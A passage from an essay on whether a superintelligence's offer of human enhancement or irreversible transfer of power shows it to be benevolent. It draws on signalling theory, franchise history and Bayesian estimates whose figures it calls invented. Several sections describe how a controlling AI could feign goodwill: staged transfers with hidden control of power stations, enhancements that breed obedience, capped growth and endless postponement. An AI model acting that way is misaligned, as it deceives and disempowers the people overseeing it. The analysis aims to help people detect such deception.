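While a keeper still needs people to run the chip factories and power stations, it gains from their trust and so has a strong reason to seem kind. Once it can manage without them, it has less reason to pretend. Generosity at that stage is therefore better evidence that it values people in some way, though it might value them only as a conservationist values pandas.

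Suppose a steward and a keeper are equally likely at the start, and that a steward would offer enhancement 90% of the time and a keeper 60% of the time. After an offer:

probability of a steward = 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%

The offer raises the probability by only ten points. Without an offer, the probability would fall to 20%. All these inputs are invented, and the result depends on them.

People might learn little from more gifts like this. Ten would raise the odds of a steward to about 58 to 1 if they were independent pieces of evidence, but a keeper that gave the first one to win people's trust would have the same reason to give the other nine.

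People would also have no good way to check the 60%. Spence's employer hires many workers, sees how they turn out and corrects his beliefs. Grafen points out that a skilled signaller will choose signals that seem to require a large sacrifice but don't, for reasons only it knows. He adds that animals cannot be fooled on average, because natural selection has shaped how they respond. People living under the first superintelligence would have no earlier ones to learn from, and it would know far better than they did how much it was giving up.

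### Powers that the AI cannot take back

A keeper would give up much more if it gave people abilities and powers that they could use against it and that it could not take back. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, explains how negotiators can make themselves more convincing through a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". For example, corporations benefit from their legal right to be sued, because few people would lend money to a company without it. Similarly, two countries that agree not to use an island for military purposes may have to make it useless to both of them.

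If no court could enforce a judgment against a superintelligence, it could not make a promise binding by agreeing to be sued, and would instead have to change what it was able to do. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could reassure its adversaries if AI gave it a decisive advantage over them. Besides costly signals, it discusses "foreclosure guarantees", actions that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to trample its adversaries afterwards.

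If the AI has to keep supplying Ruth's treatment, it has power over her. It could reduce that power by publishing the method so that human clinics could provide the treatment themselves. It could go further and give people sole control of the electricity for its main computers, or help them build a second AI outside its control. A superintelligence might eventually get around any of these arrangements. But a keeper would be risking everything it wanted by offering them, whereas a steward would want people to be able to refuse.

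Suppose 70% of stewards would make an irreversible transfer of power like this, and only 5% of keepers. From even odds, a transfer would give:

probability of a steward = 0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.05) = about 93%

These figures are invented too. The keeper's 5% matters most. If it were 20%, the answer would fall to 78%, while raising the steward's 70% to 100% would only lift the answer to 95%. The starting estimate also matters. Someone who initially gave the AI a 10% chance of being a steward would reach 14% after an ordinary offer of enhancement and 61% after a transfer of power.

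### Votes instead of promises

In the nineteenth century, ruling elites in several European countries gave poorer men the vote, although they could expect those men to vote for higher taxes on the rich. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that the elites feared revolution and that promises alone would not have prevented it. A government might promise to help the poor while crowds were in the streets and stop helping once the crowds went home, but poorer men who had been given the vote would still have it the following year.

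On this account, promises are more believable where the poor can often threaten revolt. Acemoglu and Robinson think this helps explain why Germany, which had Europe's strongest workers' movement, responded to it with a welfare state and gave workers little real power. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) notes that they later corrected the formal proposition behind this argument.

Historians and political scientists disagree about how well the theory fits the evidence. Osborne (2024) argues in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"* that Acemoglu and Robinson misinterpret statements by Earl Grey, the prime minister behind Britain's 1832 reform. Daniel Treisman's *Democracy by Mistake* (2020) finds that deliberate choices by rulers may explain up to about a third of democratizations since 1800, and attributes most of the others to rulers' mistakes. The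 Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in its background paper for the economics prize that Acemoglu and Robinson shared, objects that Treisman defines mistakes very broadly. It also cites a study in which more than half of about 60 transitions between 1980 and 2000 involved conflict over the distribution of wealth.

If Acemoglu and Robinson are right, elites gave up power out of fear, so a transfer of power is not always a sign of kindness. But a superintelligence that nobody could overthrow would have no such fear. In the Academy's simplified version of the model, elites keep power and tax the poor as heavily as they can if the poor would lose too much by revolting. An invulnerable AI that gave up power would therefore show more goodwill than Earl Grey's government did. The mistakes Treisman describes suggest that the 5% could be keepers that misjudged what they were giving away, though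 a superintelligence would presumably misjudge less often than a king.

In another version of the Academy's model, elites can bind themselves to their promises. They then never extend the vote, because both sides can do better by striking a bargain. If engineers could examine a superintelligence well enough to prove that it would keep its word, people might accept a promise instead of power. By then, people could probably also find out directly whether it was a steward.

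### How a keeper could imitate the signal

A transfer of power is strong evidence of a steward only if people can tell a real transfer from a fake. Suppose another 30% of keepers staged a transfer that looked real. The share of keepers that appear to transfer power would rise from 5% to 35%, and the probability of a steward after an apparent transfer would fall from 93% to 67%, not much higher than after an ordinary offer.

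A keeper might give people formal power while keeping actual control. The Academy's example of this kind of "captured democracy" is the American South after the Civil War. Former slaves gained the vote, but landowners kept much of the plantation system through intimidation, violence and restrictions on workers' movement, and later by taking the vote away. An AI could give people the controls of its power stations but keep a hidden way to run them. It could also reverse a genuine transfer of power. France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, but new restrictions took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850, and Louis-Napoleon seized power the next year.

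The treatment could make people more obedient. If it improved Ruth's reasoning but also made her fonder of the AI, she might use any power the AI gave her exactly as the AI wished. Her gratitude would prove no more than the gratitude of the humanoids' inventor after they operated on his brain. People could partly protect themselves by insisting on receiving the power before the treatment, and by leaving a share of it with people who, like Mr Bloggs, had refused enhancement. But Ruth might also like the AI more because she now understood it better, and Bloggs would find it hard to tell which had happened.

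A keeper could also help people grow but stop before they became a threat to it. If it raised everyone's IQ to 150, people would notice an enormous improvement, but the keeper might be as safe as before. Acemoglu and Robinson note in a footnote that giving the vote to only some of the poor commits the elite to nothing if the rich remain the majority of voters. After Britain's 1832 reform, 813,000 people could vote and about 23 million could not. But Britain extended the vote again in 1867 and 1884, so a partial step may still begin a real transfer of power.

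A steward worried about safety would be most cautious when people were close to equalling it, but a keeper would want to stop them much earlier, before they could check its decisions and enforce a refusal. People should therefore judge their new abilities more by what they can now prevent than by how much cleverer they feel.

The easiest way to fake a sincere offer is to promise enhancement and keep postponing it. A superintelligence that wanted to keep control could release a minor treatment whenever people became impatient, much as the elites in Acemoglu and Robinson's model can calm a crowd with help that they withdraw later. Fixed criteria, outside review and an end date would make this harder.

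### Stewards that make no offer

A true steward might also fail the test by not offering enhancement. It might have no safe treatment yet, or a rival that would exploit any power it gave up. It might have asked people and found that most did not want to be enhanced. If people took the lack of an offer as proof that it was a keeper, they might try to shut down the system that was protecting them.

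A steward would find it particularly hard to transfer power irreversibly, because it could not correct its mistakes. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that AI systems' ability to make commitments can backfire by preventing recourse when the stakes are high. A steward that had given up its power to intervene could not stop a war between the people it had enhanced. Schelling describes a kidnapper who would like to free his prisoner but cannot, because the prisoner has no convincing way to promise not to inform on him. A steward with much better motives could have the same difficulty, because people might sincerely promise not to use their new powers against one another, but it could not be sure that they would keep the promise.

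A more productive worker in Spence's model may also choose not to signal. Suppose half the workers are of each type, and the employer assumes that anyone without an education is equally likely to be either. He then pays uneducated workers 1.5. With the requirement still at 1.5 units, a more productive worker would have 1.25 left after paying for her education, so she does better without it. Nobody enrols, and the employer never sees evidence against his assumption. A steward that people already trusted fairly well might likewise see no reason to take a large risk to prove itself.

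With the figures used above, seeing no transfer lowers the probability that the AI is a steward from 50% to 24%. But the 70% figure assumes that stewards have had time to act. If only 20% of stewards and 5% of keepers would transfer power within ten years, seeing no transfer by then lowers the probability only to 46%. If 90% of stewards would do it within a century, seeing none by then lowers the probability to below 10%. So people should become more suspicious as time passes without a transfer, unless the AI can explain why it is still waiting.

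Schelling suggests building trust through small bargains. If two people would each give a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other does too, they can pay in instalments, so that neither risks much at any stage. A steward could similarly give one region control of its own electricity and see how people used it. It could also give people powers that they can hand back but it cannot take back, so that they could correct a mistake. These small steps would help a steward learn whether people were ready, but they would be less useful for exposing a keeper, which could cooperate until the step that would let people stop it.

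### Whether growth can be a test

An AI that doesn't offer to help humans grow may still be a steward, because a steward can have good reasons to wait. An offer doesn't prove that the AI is a steward, since a keeper can make one while giving up little. Even after an irreversible transfer of power, there is still a 7% chance, on the invented figures, that the AI is a keeper. Enhancement alone is weak evidence of stewardship, but the evidence becomes much stronger if enhancement comes with powers that the AI cannot take back and that people can confirm are real.

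People would have reason to want enhancement even if the offer proved nothing about the AI's motives. Nineteenth-century workers could use the vote without deciding whether the men who gave it to them had acted out of kindness or fear.
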